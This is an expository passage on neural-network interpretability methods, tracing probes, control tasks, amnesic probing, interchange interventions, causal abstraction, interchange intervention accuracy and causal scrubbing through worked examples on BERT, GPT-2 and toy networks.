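An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. The plain one learned its training pairs almost perfectly but got barely half of the new ones right, which looks more like memorising than like reasoning. Doubling the size of the word vectors did not help. Geiger and colleagues blamed the design of the standard networks. Most of them squeeze each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, while natural logic compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The two successful networks had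 the linguists' tree built into them. (A BERT-based network without the tree reached 88% two years later.)

Researchers still disagree about this notion of fairness. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) considers COGS, a dataset that tests whether networks can handle familiar phrases in new grammatical positions. For example, "the cake on the table" might appear as a subject when training only had such phrases as objects. Three of the COGS tasks are unfair in the 2019 sense, but the paper argues that this does not make them ill-posed. It also notes some confusion over whether the condition is only sufficient for fairness, as the 2019 definition has it, or also necessary. The definition also depends on a learner that can only memorise, whereas people usually guess correctly that a phrase means the same thing in a new position.

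Even a fair test of behaviour can't settle the question about a network's internal structure. In 2020 Geiger and colleagues wrote that such tests give useful evidence but "cannot conclusively diagnose systematicity". A network that had only memorised the label for each pair of words, with and without "not", would pass a test made of new sentences if every pair had appeared in training. A test designer can rule out this shortcut by withholding the pairs from training too, but there may be others that nobody has thought of, so researchers had to look inside the network to find out what it was doing.

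### How a probe works

The usual tool for this was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal states. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents the tense of a sentence. The researcher runs the network on many sentences, records a vector of activations for each, and labels each vector "past" or "present". The researcher then trains the probe on some of the vectors, leaving the network unchanged, and tests it on the rest. If the probe labels those accurately, the vectors contain information about tense.

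Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, used probes to test hypotheses about whole algorithms. They trained small recurrent networks to solve spelled-out arithmetic problems, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time. They considered two strategies. A recursive strategy solves the innermost bracket first and stores the unfinished outer parts for later. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3 in this example, the recursive strategy should hold 2 − 3 = −1 and the cumulative strategy 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

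The team trained two sets of probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, one to predict the recursive values and the other to predict the cumulative values. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The match was imperfect, because the cumulative probes did poorly on expressions whose brackets cluster on the right, and the network's running total seemed to change smoothly rather than in jumps. Hupkes and her co-authors concluded that the network roughly followed the cumulative strategy.

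This comes close to comparing a low-level model with two candidate high-level models. But the probes only observed the network, so they could not rule out that a probe had computed the property itself or had found information that the network never used.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the first gap. Imagine a probe that predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. If the vectors identify the words, a powerful probe could simply memorise that "dog" is a noun. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "the" as an adverb. A probe can only learn this control task by memorising it. They defined

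selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech using ELMo, a language model of the time. A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A more powerful probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could learn almost any labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by just 0.1 points.

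Selectivity can also change which layer of a network seems to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The probes may have done better on the first layer only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. Control tasks have nevertheless become routine, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a standard check. Researchers now adapt them to test for the particular shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden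 States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat their controls.

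### Information that the network does not use

A perfectly selective probe would still leave the second gap. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues showed this with a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. It has three units in its middle layer:

- h₁ = i + j
- h₂ = i + j + k
- h₃ = k
- output = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃

One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. A probe seems to confirm this, finding i + j in h₁ and k in h₃ without a single error. The probe needs no training because it only copies the number it reads, so it can't have memorised anything.

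When the network receives the numbers 1, 2 and 3, its middle units are 3, 6 and 3, and its output is 6. If we set h₁ to 9, its value for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the supposed algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The network still returns 6, because it adds all three numbers at once in h₂, and neither unit that the probe read affects the output. The probe's results were right about what the units encode, but they made a false account of the algorithm look correct.

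Geiger and his co-authors chose those weights by hand, so the example shows only that this is possible. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found something similar in trained networks. They took a large NLI dataset and kept only the pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network tell entailment from contradiction. They trained networks on these pairs, then probed them for tense. The probe scored 82.8% on one LSTM-based network and 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%.

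Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When similar networks started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%. That was still above chance, and still about the same whether or not the training data made tense useful.

The team also tried an artificial task in which one string of letters "entails" another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. It had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect from the network's internal states, with accuracy well above chance, whether a string contained a c. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information, probably because they had less room for it. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that probes should not be used to pinpoint what a network relies on, although they remain useful for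 identifying what information is available to a later system.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further by removing the information. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's internal vectors, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat a constant guess. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

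| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect both parts of speech and the starts of phrases in BERT. Removing information about parts of speech badly damaged BERT's predictions, far more than random removal did, but removing information about the starts of phrases did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085).

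These results apply to BERT's final layer, when BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the team hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. The removal method was also somewhat imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two out of three cases it did less damage than random removal, which should not happen if a property matters and the method removes it cleanly. Newer methods did not have this problem, so the general approach is better supported than some of the original numbers.

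### The first interventions

Removing information from a network can show that the network needs it, but not how the network uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues did this with subject–verb agreement in *Under the Hood* (2018). In a sentence such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests ...", the verb has to agree with "estimate", several words earlier. Nouns in between can mislead a language model if they differ in number from the subject.

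Their LSTM language model preferred the correct verb in 78.1% of a set of difficult sentences. Probes for singular and plural showed that when the model preferred the wrong verb, its internal states often represented the number less clearly already at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

The team therefore stopped the model just after the subject and let a probe predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They used the correct answer to calculate how to change the activations to reduce the probe's error. They then changed the activations slightly in that direction and let the model process the rest of the sentence as usual. With this change, the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 85.4% of the sentences. On sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. In the sentence about the estimate,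 the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but after the change "suggests" was clearly more probable.

This was good evidence that the probe had found something the model uses, since changing a part like h₁ in the addition network would have had no effect. But the change affected many activations at once, and the researchers had chosen it to satisfy the probe, so it might have altered other information too. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes gradient-based interventions like this one as powerful but "less controllable".

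Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, let the network produce the new values from another input instead of designing them by hand. They adapted mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through intermediate steps. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease as well. In a language model, the input takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or other component takes the place of the aspirin.

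They applied this to gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Write y for this ratio. The team defined three effects of changing "nurse" to "man", relative to the original ratio:

- Total effect: y(man) / y(nurse) − 1. Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
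- Indirect effect through a neuron: keep "nurse" in the sentence, but give the neuron the value that it has for "man".
- Direct effect: put "man" in the sentence, but hold the neuron at the value that it has for "nurse".

Suppose that setting one neuron to its value for "man" doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28. The neuron's indirect effect would be 1, a small part of the total effect of 92.6.

The researchers used 2,873 sentences about professions to measure the effects of neurons. They used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun to measure the effects of attention heads, which control how much the vector for one word draws on other words. One sentence began "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model had to choose between "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The researchers then changed "she" to "he".

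The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six of those heads were in two neighbouring layers near the middle. The most influential neurons were elsewhere, mainly in the word vectors and the first layer. A network with random weights showed no such pattern in its attention heads. The total effect was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the parts of a network can interact in complicated ways.

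An indirect effect measures how much a component matters, but not what it computes. To interpret the three most influential heads, the researchers looked at which words each one attended to. One attended mainly to the person who fitted the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person. These descriptions are plausible, but the researchers could not test them because they had no high-level model to predict what should happen when a head received a value from a different sentence.

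## Interchange interventions on natural language inference models

A researcher has to intervene on an algorithm as well as on the network to predict what should happen when part of the network receives a value from a different sentence. Thomas Icard, who had published on both natural logic and causality, had already worked out what it means to intervene on an algorithm.

### Programs as causal models

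*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) starts from the meaning of sentences such as "If Alf were in trouble, Bea would go to help". Philosophers and linguists often explain these with causal models, in which they set "Alf is in trouble" to true and see whether Bea goes. Icard proposed using computer programs as the models. A program computes its variables step by step, so it determines what would happen if one of them were held fixed. Icard defines an intervention as a change to the program that gives the chosen variables their new values at the start and blocks any later instruction that would change them.

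One of Icard's examples has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each help Alf unless the other is already on the way. Let A be 1 if Alf is in trouble, let B and C be 1 if Bea and Cam go to help, and let D and E be 1 if they intend to. Everything starts at 0, and the program runs once:

1. If A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1.
2. If A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1.
3. Set B to D.
4. Set C to E.

If we set A to 1, both neighbours go, because neither has left when the other looks. If we set A to 1 and also hold B at 1, Cam stays home, because the second instruction no longer applies. A structural causal model cannot give both results. Its predictions are solutions to a set of equations, so if setting A to 1 makes B and C equal to 1, setting both A and B to 1 must leave C at 1.

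The two approaches differ here because the neighbours' decisions depend on each other. The algorithm for "not" has no such circular dependence, so it makes the same predictions whether one treats it as a program or as a set of equations. The idea that mattered for neural networks was the simpler one that an algorithm has variables on which one can intervene. In 2020 Geiger and colleagues cited Icard's paper for the view that causality is about what would happen if things were different, and described the role of an algorithm's variable in those terms.

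### A dataset about "not"

Geiger and colleagues first needed sentences on which the algorithm for "not" gives the right answer. They took sentences from the photo-caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues, picked a noun in each, and looked up more general and more specific words in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Each replacement, such as "flowers" for "plants", gives a pair of sentences. Each pair gives two examples, one in each order, and one is an entailment while the other is neutral. The resulting dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 examples. In 1,202, "not" applies to the changed noun, and in the other 1,476 no negation does.

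The three networks tested, BERT, ESIM and DECOMP, had learned the task from the photo captions alone. ESIM and DECOMP are older designs than BERT and match up the words of the two sentences. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on MoNLI.

| Test | BERT | DECOMP | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo captions | 90.8% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| MoNLI without "not" | 94.4% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| MoNLI with "not" | 2.2% | 16.1% | 39.4% |

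A score of 2.2% is far worse than guessing. BERT evidently identified which word was more specific but answered as if "not" were absent. Geiger and colleagues attributed this to the training data, since only 38 of the photo-caption examples had a negation in both sentences. Adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples made almost no difference, probably because few of them depended on this kind of reasoning.

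They therefore continued training the networks on some of the MoNLI examples with "not". To rule out memorising, they used different words in the training examples (such as "person", "instrument" and "food") and the test examples (such as "dog", "building" and "ball"). All three networks learned to pass this test, but ESIM and DECOMP got worse at the photo captions in the process. BERT did well on both, scoring 94.5% on the new test and 90.5% on the captions. A BERT with no earlier training on other text scored only 62.3% on the new test, so general knowledge of words mattered a great deal.

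### The interchange intervention

The researchers then asked whether BERT had learned the algorithm for "not", which they called INFER. Its one intermediate variable, *lexrel*, records which of the two words is more specific. This is R in the formula L = |R − N|, where N is 1 if "not" is present and L is 1 for entailment.

Their test of this was the interchange intervention, which takes two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the state at some location. The researcher then runs the network on the base, but replaces the state at that location with the recorded one. In symbols, for a model M and a location or variable V, the result is

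M with V set to V(source), run on the base.

The same definition applies to an algorithm, where V is one of its variables. The algorithm therefore predicts what the network should do.

Here is an example with word pairs from the paper:

- Base: "The park does not have trees", "The park does not have elms". R = 0 and N = 1, so L = 1, which means entailment.
- Source: "The pugs are asleep", "The dogs are asleep". R = 1 and N = 0, so L = 1, which also means entailment.

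Moving R from the source to the base gives R = 1 and N = 1, so L = 0 and the algorithm predicts "neutral". If BERT stores R at the chosen location and uses it in the same way, its answer should also change to "neutral". This is a demanding prediction because it differs from the correct answer to both examples. BERT would still answer "entailment" if the location had no effect on the output, or if it held the source's final answer instead of the relation between the two words in the source.

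Vig and colleagues had measured only how much such a swap changed GPT-2's output. Here the algorithm specifies what the new output should be, so an interchange can succeed or fail.

### The search for the variable in BERT

The algorithm does not specify where in BERT to look for R. Geiger and colleagues considered 36 locations, three in each of BERT's twelve layers: the changed word in the premise, the changed word in the hypothesis, and the marker at the start of the input, which is where BERT's final answer is read. They assumed that BERT uses the same location for every example.

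A complete test of one location pairs every example as the base with every example as the source, which takes about 7 million interchanges. Testing all 36 locations would have taken more than 250 million, so the team first ran a random sample at each location. The most promising location was in the third layer, above the changed word in the hypothesis, and the team tested it in full.

The researchers did not expect every interchange to succeed, so they looked for subsets of MoNLI on which every interchange did. In a graph where each point is an example and a line joins two examples if the interchange succeeds in both directions, such a subset is a clique, meaning that a line joins every pair of its members. On a clique, BERT's output matches the algorithm's for every possible interchange, so the claim that BERT follows the algorithm holds there without exceptions.

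A clique can also be worthless as evidence, because one can form even at a location that has no effect on BERT's output. In half of MoNLI, the premise has the more specific word, so R is always 1. Moving R between two of these examples should leave the output unchanged, as would any interchange at a location with no effect. If BERT answered all 1,339 of these examples correctly, they would therefore form a huge clique. To exclude such cases, Geiger and colleagues counted only cliques with at least one pair for which the interchange changed the output.

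Finding the largest clique in a graph is computationally hard, so the study used a quick approximate method. It first removed examples with too few output-changing links, then repeatedly removed the least connected example until only a clique was left. This method found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

To judge these numbers, they supposed that every interchange randomised BERT's answer, so that each pair of examples was joined by a line with probability one half. Cliques of more than 20 examples would then practically never occur. This comparison rules out pure noise, but it is lenient because interchanges between examples with the same R succeed automatically wherever a location has little influence. Large cliques can therefore form much more easily than they would at random. Requiring one output-changing pair only partly corrects for this.

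The largest clique also covers just under 4% of MoNLI. Its more specific words come from only 13 of the 69 in the dataset, whereas random samples of 98 examples consistently contained more than 30. BERT may therefore have represented the relation differently for different groups of words, though Geiger and colleagues said it was hard to tell exactly what this meant. They also noted that larger cliques might exist, since they had searched only a few locations, BERT might spread the variable over parts of several vectors, and their method might have missed the largest clique.

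A comparison with probes gave clearer support for the method. One probe was trained to read R from the third layer and another from the eleventh, both above the same word. Each probe also had a control task with random labels.

| Location | Probe accuracy | Control accuracy | Consistent subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third layer | 99% | 72% | Up to 98 examples |
| Eleventh layer | 100% | 71% | None found |

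The probes did not distinguish the two locations, even with the control Hewitt and Liang recommended, but the interchange interventions did. By the eleventh layer, BERT had probably already moved the relevant information to the position where it produces its answer, so the probe found a leftover copy.

### From modularity to algorithms

The paper changed considerably between July 2020 and its publication in November, although the interchange results stayed the same. The July version is about systematicity and the modular internal structure it requires. It presents interchange interventions as the way to find that structure and calls the large cliques "conclusive evidence" of it on several subsets of MoNLI.

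The November version, presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop, is more cautious. In the July version, BERT "implements a modular representation" on a subset of examples, while in the November version it "mimics the causal dynamics" of INFER on that subset. The November version treats interventions as one of four methods, alongside probes and two kinds of behavioural test, and concludes that BERT has at least partly learned the theory behind MoNLI "at an algorithmic level". This phrase refers to the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out.

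After this change, a successful experiment was evidence that BERT shared an algorithm's causal dynamics, rather than evidence that BERT was modular. Researchers can disagree about how separate a single system's parts must be for it to count as modular. Sharing causal dynamics is a relation between a detailed system and a simple one, and theorists of causality had spent several years defining relations of that kind. The paper did not yet use their definitions. It gave a condition for BERT to match the algorithm, but did not derive it from a general theory of when one causal model describes another.

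### Causal abstraction as the missing theory

In 2021 Geiger and Potts, now working with Hanson Lu and with Icard himself, connected the method to Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues described the resulting method in three stages:

1. State a hypothesis as a high-level causal model.
2. Search for a variable alignment, which assigns each high-level variable to a location in the network.
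3. Use interchange interventions to test whether each location has the same effects as its variable.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is again that it adds the first two, stores the third separately, and then adds it to their sum. If the hypothesis is right, then with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, replacing the base's first sum, 3, with the source's, 9, must change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The network for which probing gave a misleading result fails this test.

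One success is weak evidence, since a network could return 12 for other reasons. If each of the three numbers is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. The hypothesis about the first sum is correct only if the intervention succeeds on every pair. The stored third number has to be tested separately.

An appendix proves that success on all pairs makes the high-level model a constructive abstraction of the network. For a language model, the word vectors are the clusters for the input variables, the chosen location is the cluster for the intermediate variable, and the output is the cluster for the label. The other vectors don't correspond to any high-level variable. At the chosen location, the map τ from low-level to high-level states assigns each vector the value that the intermediate variable has for the input that produced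 the vector.

τ is therefore defined only for vectors that the network produces on some input in the dataset. The dataset thus determines the allowed interventions, which Rubenstein and Beckers each had to choose carefully. A researcher may set the location only to states it reaches on those inputs. This restriction is convenient because nobody knows what an arbitrary vector of several hundred numbers should correspond to in the algorithm. It also makes the conclusion relative to the dataset, so a larger dataset could overturn it.

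### Testing the tree of natural logic

The main 2021 experiment used MQNLI, the dataset of sentences with several quantifiers, and its tree of natural logic relations. A version of BERT labelled 88.5% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 46.3% for a bidirectional LSTM.

The full tree has many variables, so Geiger and colleagues tested them one at a time. For each variable, they reduced the tree to a small model with only the input words, that variable and the final label. For instance, the variable for the object noun phrases holds the relation between the last phrase of the premise and that of the hypothesis.

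A simplified case, adapted from the paper, shows what the small models predict:

- Base: "Some happy baker sings", "No baker sings". The label is contradiction, and "happy baker" entails "baker".
- Source: "Every baker sings", "Some happy baker sings". The label is entailment, and "baker" stands in reverse entailment to "happy baker".

Moving the relation between the noun phrases into the base is equivalent to comparing "Some baker sings" with "No happy baker sings". These sentences are neutral, because the baker who sings may be unhappy. Again, the prediction matches neither original label.

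For each variable, the team chose a few positions in the sentence by hand and tested them in eleven of BERT's twelve layers. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, ran all million ordered pairs at each location, and looked for the largest clique with at least one interchange that should change the label. These were some of the results, as shares of the 1,000 examples:

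| Variable | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between object noun phrases | 0.7% | 38.3% |
| Negation | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Relation between object adjectives | 0.9% | 14.1% |
| Subject quantifiers | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Relation between verbs | 0.4% | 11.4% |
| Relation between subject adjectives | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Relation between subject nouns | 1.2% | 5.5% |

The best result was for the object noun phrases, where BERT's behaviour matched the small model's under every interchange on 383 of the 1,000 examples. This result came from the fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's last phrase, which is an unexpected place to find a relation between four words in two sentences. For the LSTM, no variable reached more than 2.5%, but the LSTM is a weak comparison because it had barely learned the task.

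The team also tested whether slightly different hypotheses would do as well. The relation between object noun phrases depends on four words, an adjective and a noun in each sentence. They tried leaving out one or two of these words, or adding one from elsewhere. Every alternative gave a smaller clique, but leaving out both adjectives reduced it from 38.3% to 8.8%, while adding the subject noun of the premise reduced it only to 37.2%. The team could therefore rule out some rival accounts of what the location contains much more firmly than others.

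Probes again detected the relation at almost every location tested, while interchange interventions gave evidence for it at only a few. BERT answered all 1,000 sampled examples correctly, but even under the best variable alignment, 617 of them were outside the clique. BERT might handle those with a different algorithm, or with the same algorithm at a different location.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

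Geiger and colleagues gave two reasons for measuring cliques. First, abstraction holds in full on a clique, whereas they saw no theoretical basis for simply counting successful pairs. Second, one output-changing pair is enough to guarantee that the network uses the variable. Within months, however, the Stanford group adopted a measure that counts successful pairs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, called it interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n possible inputs, it is

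IIA = (number of ordered pairs of base and source for which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts) / n².

If there are too many pairs to test, a random sample gives an estimate. An IIA of 1 over all pairs means every interchange succeeds, which is the condition in the 2021 proof. Lower values measure partial success.

The same paper has a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true:

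- h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
- The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.

The network is correct on all four inputs. When both inputs are true, h₁ + h₂ is 1.05, and otherwise it is at most 0.55. The hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ stores the second. When the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and h₁ is taken from the source, the high-level model has two true values and outputs "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible interchanges fail like this, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%.

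This happens because each hidden unit also carries a little of the other input, and the network gets past 1 only with those small contributions. No ordinary input puts the network into the state (0.45, 0.5), so testing its normal behaviour would never reveal the problem. One step of training on interchanges, the paper's main subject, corrected the weights and raised the IIA to 100%. In a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab, members of the group argued that this kind of hidden mismatch matters when safety or fairness requires a network to follow a particular causal model.

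IIA and clique size can give very different impressions of the same network. Take a made-up set of six examples, divided into three groups of two. Suppose that an interchange succeeds between examples from different groups and fails between the two members of the same group. (Using an example as its own source changes nothing, so that also counts as a success.) Then 30 of the 36 interchanges succeed, for an IIA of 83%. But a consistent subset can include only one example from each group, so the largest has three. With more examples, the gap widens:

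| Examples | Groups | Successful interchanges | IIA | Largest consistent subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 groups of 2 | 30 of 36 | 83% | 3 examples (50%) |
| 100 | 10 groups of 10 | 9,100 of 10,000 | 91% | 10 examples (10%) |
| 1,000 | 10 groups of 100 | 901,000 of 1,000,000 | 90% | 10 examples (1%) |

In the last row, nine in ten interchanges succeed, but the high-level model is an exact description on only 1% of the examples. A large clique can also occur with a low overall success rate. The clique of 383 examples in BERT guarantees success on only 383 × 383 of the million pairs, or about 15%, and the other pairs may succeed or fail.

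The table also suggests why IIA was more practical. It hardly changes between 100 and 1,000 examples, while the share of examples in the largest clique falls by a factor of ten. Researchers can estimate IIA from a modest random sample, without solving a hard search problem, and compare it across studies. But they lose the guarantee of an identifiable set of inputs on which the explanation has no exceptions.

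An IIA also needs a baseline. In MoNLI, the base and the source have the same value of R in exactly half of all ordered pairs, and for those pairs the algorithm predicts no change. In a network that answers everything correctly, a location with no influence on the output would therefore have an IIA of 50%. The clique measure excluded such cases by requiring a pair for which the intervention changed the output. With IIA, researchers have to exclude them by choosing suitable pairs or by comparing the score with that of a location known to be irrelevant.

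Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has since become the usual measure. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, defines it as the proportion of examples on which the intervened network and algorithm agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls it a "graded measure of abstraction", and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is.

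Later work has also returned to looking for subsets of inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 to add three numbers. The network still stored the three numbers separately in the early layers and had added them all by the eleventh. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis about which numbers it had already added was only partly accurate. The researchers therefore let different high-level models explain different inputs, and let some inputs go unexplained. The higher the IIA they required, the fewer inputs their combined model could explain. Reporting both the IIA and the share of inputs explained recovers some of the information that the clique measure provided.

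### Assumptions of the early experiments

Theorists of causality had taken the high-level model as given, but in these experiments it came from linguistics. Geiger and colleagues recommended adapting hypotheses from linguistics and cognitive science, and natural logic offered an unusually precise one for quantifiers and negation. In both experiments, the rules that generated the correct labels also served as the hypothesis about the network. That was a reasonable first guess, since a network that gets the labels right has to compute something equivalent. But the method only tests hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. If BERT solves the task in a way that no linguist has described, the experiment produces a low score but no clue to the algorithm BERT actually uses. For many things that language models do, there is no theory comparable to natural logic.

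The experiments also treated whole vectors as the units of the network, so each interchange replaced all 768 numbers in a BERT vector at once. The vector above "elms" presumably contains information about that word, its place in the sentence and its grammatical role, as well as the relation between "trees" and "elms". Replacing it with a vector from a sentence about pugs and dogs changes all of this information. The interchange can fail because it damages something else, even if BERT does store the relation there. This may be one reason why the cliques in MoNLI contained so few different words. A test that replaces only one vector would also miss a variable that BERT spreads over several.

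Finally, the researchers compared only the network's final label, not the probabilities behind it. With two or three possible labels, a network will sometimes give the predicted one by luck, so the number and variety of interchanges matter a great deal. Comparing only outputs also limited what the tests could show about the tree for MQNLI. According to the tree, BERT should compute the relation between two noun phrases from the relation between their nouns and the relation between their adjectives. Testing this would mean changing the state for the nouns and checking that the state for the noun phrases changes to match. The 2021 experiments tested each variable in a separate small model and compared only final labels, so they gave evidence for individual steps but did not test how one intermediate step feeds into the next.

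## Causal scrubbing and related tests from AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers came to causal abstraction partly through their own work, so the theory did not simply pass from causality research to natural language processing and then to AI safety. One safety researcher was writing about causal abstraction before the first Stanford experiments appeared. Others developed a test much like the Stanford one from their own studies of networks. They knew the Stanford papers but credited different work as their inspiration.

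### Other routes to the same idea

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, began posting about causal abstraction on the forum LessWrong in 2019. Wentworth also reviewed Beckers and Halpern's work there, as Jenner (2023) notes in *Research agenda formalizing abstractions of computations*. The theory of causality therefore reached safety researchers without passing through linguistics. Wentworth wanted to know which summaries of a system are natural. This question is broader than whether BERT follows a particular algorithm, and Wentworth posed it without a test to run on a trained network.

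Researchers who studied circuits arrived at interventions by experiment. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out some behaviour. To find one, researchers use activation patching, an interchange intervention without an algorithm to predict the new output, and measure only how much the output changes. Activation patching has roots in natural language processing. Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 study of GPT-2 by Vig's team with popularising this kind of work.

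Patching a component affects everything downstream of it. Path patching changes only what the component sends along a chosen route. Here is a made-up network that triples a number x:

- a = x
- b = 2a
- output = a + b

For the input 1, the output is 3. If we patch a with its value from the input 5, b becomes 10 and the output becomes 15. With path patching, we can send the 5 only to b while the output still receives the original 1 directly from a, which gives 1 + 10 = 11. If we instead send the 5 only along the direct path from a to the output, we get 5 + 2 = 7.

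In 2022 Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and others used path patching to work out how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To check the circuit they found, they replaced all activations outside it with averages. Other circuit studies used different checks, and readers had to understand each study in depth to judge whether its checks were good enough.

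### How causal scrubbing works

In December 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Causal Scrubbing*, an attempt to replace these improvised checks with a single procedure. The researchers wanted something like property-based testing in software, where a tool automatically generates checks from a statement of what the code should do.

A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the proposed explanation, and a correspondence that matches each node in the explanation to a node in the network. If one step feeds another in the explanation, the matching nodes in the network must be connected in the same direction. Researchers may rewrite the network's graph first, as long as the new version gives the same output for every input.

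If a hypothesis of this kind is correct, certain replacements should make no difference. Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of the two is. Component C also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis C and the third number are irrelevant. In the example run below, the first two inputs are Redwood's and the rest are illustrative.

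1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is "true".
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For D, all that should matter is whether either of the first two numbers is above 3, so draw another input that matches in this respect, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that matches (8, 0, 4) in having a first number above 3, such as (6, 1, 2). For B, draw one whose second number is not above 3, such as (2, 3, 9). For C, draw any input at all, such as (1, 7, 5).
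4. Only the first number should matter to A, so take the other two from a random input. A now runs on (6, 4, 0). Do the same for B, which runs on (9, 3, 8).
5. Compute D from these states of A, B and C, and compare the network's answer with the correct answer for the reference input.

The network receives none of the reference numbers, but if the hypothesis is right, it should still answer "true". Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and average the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are.

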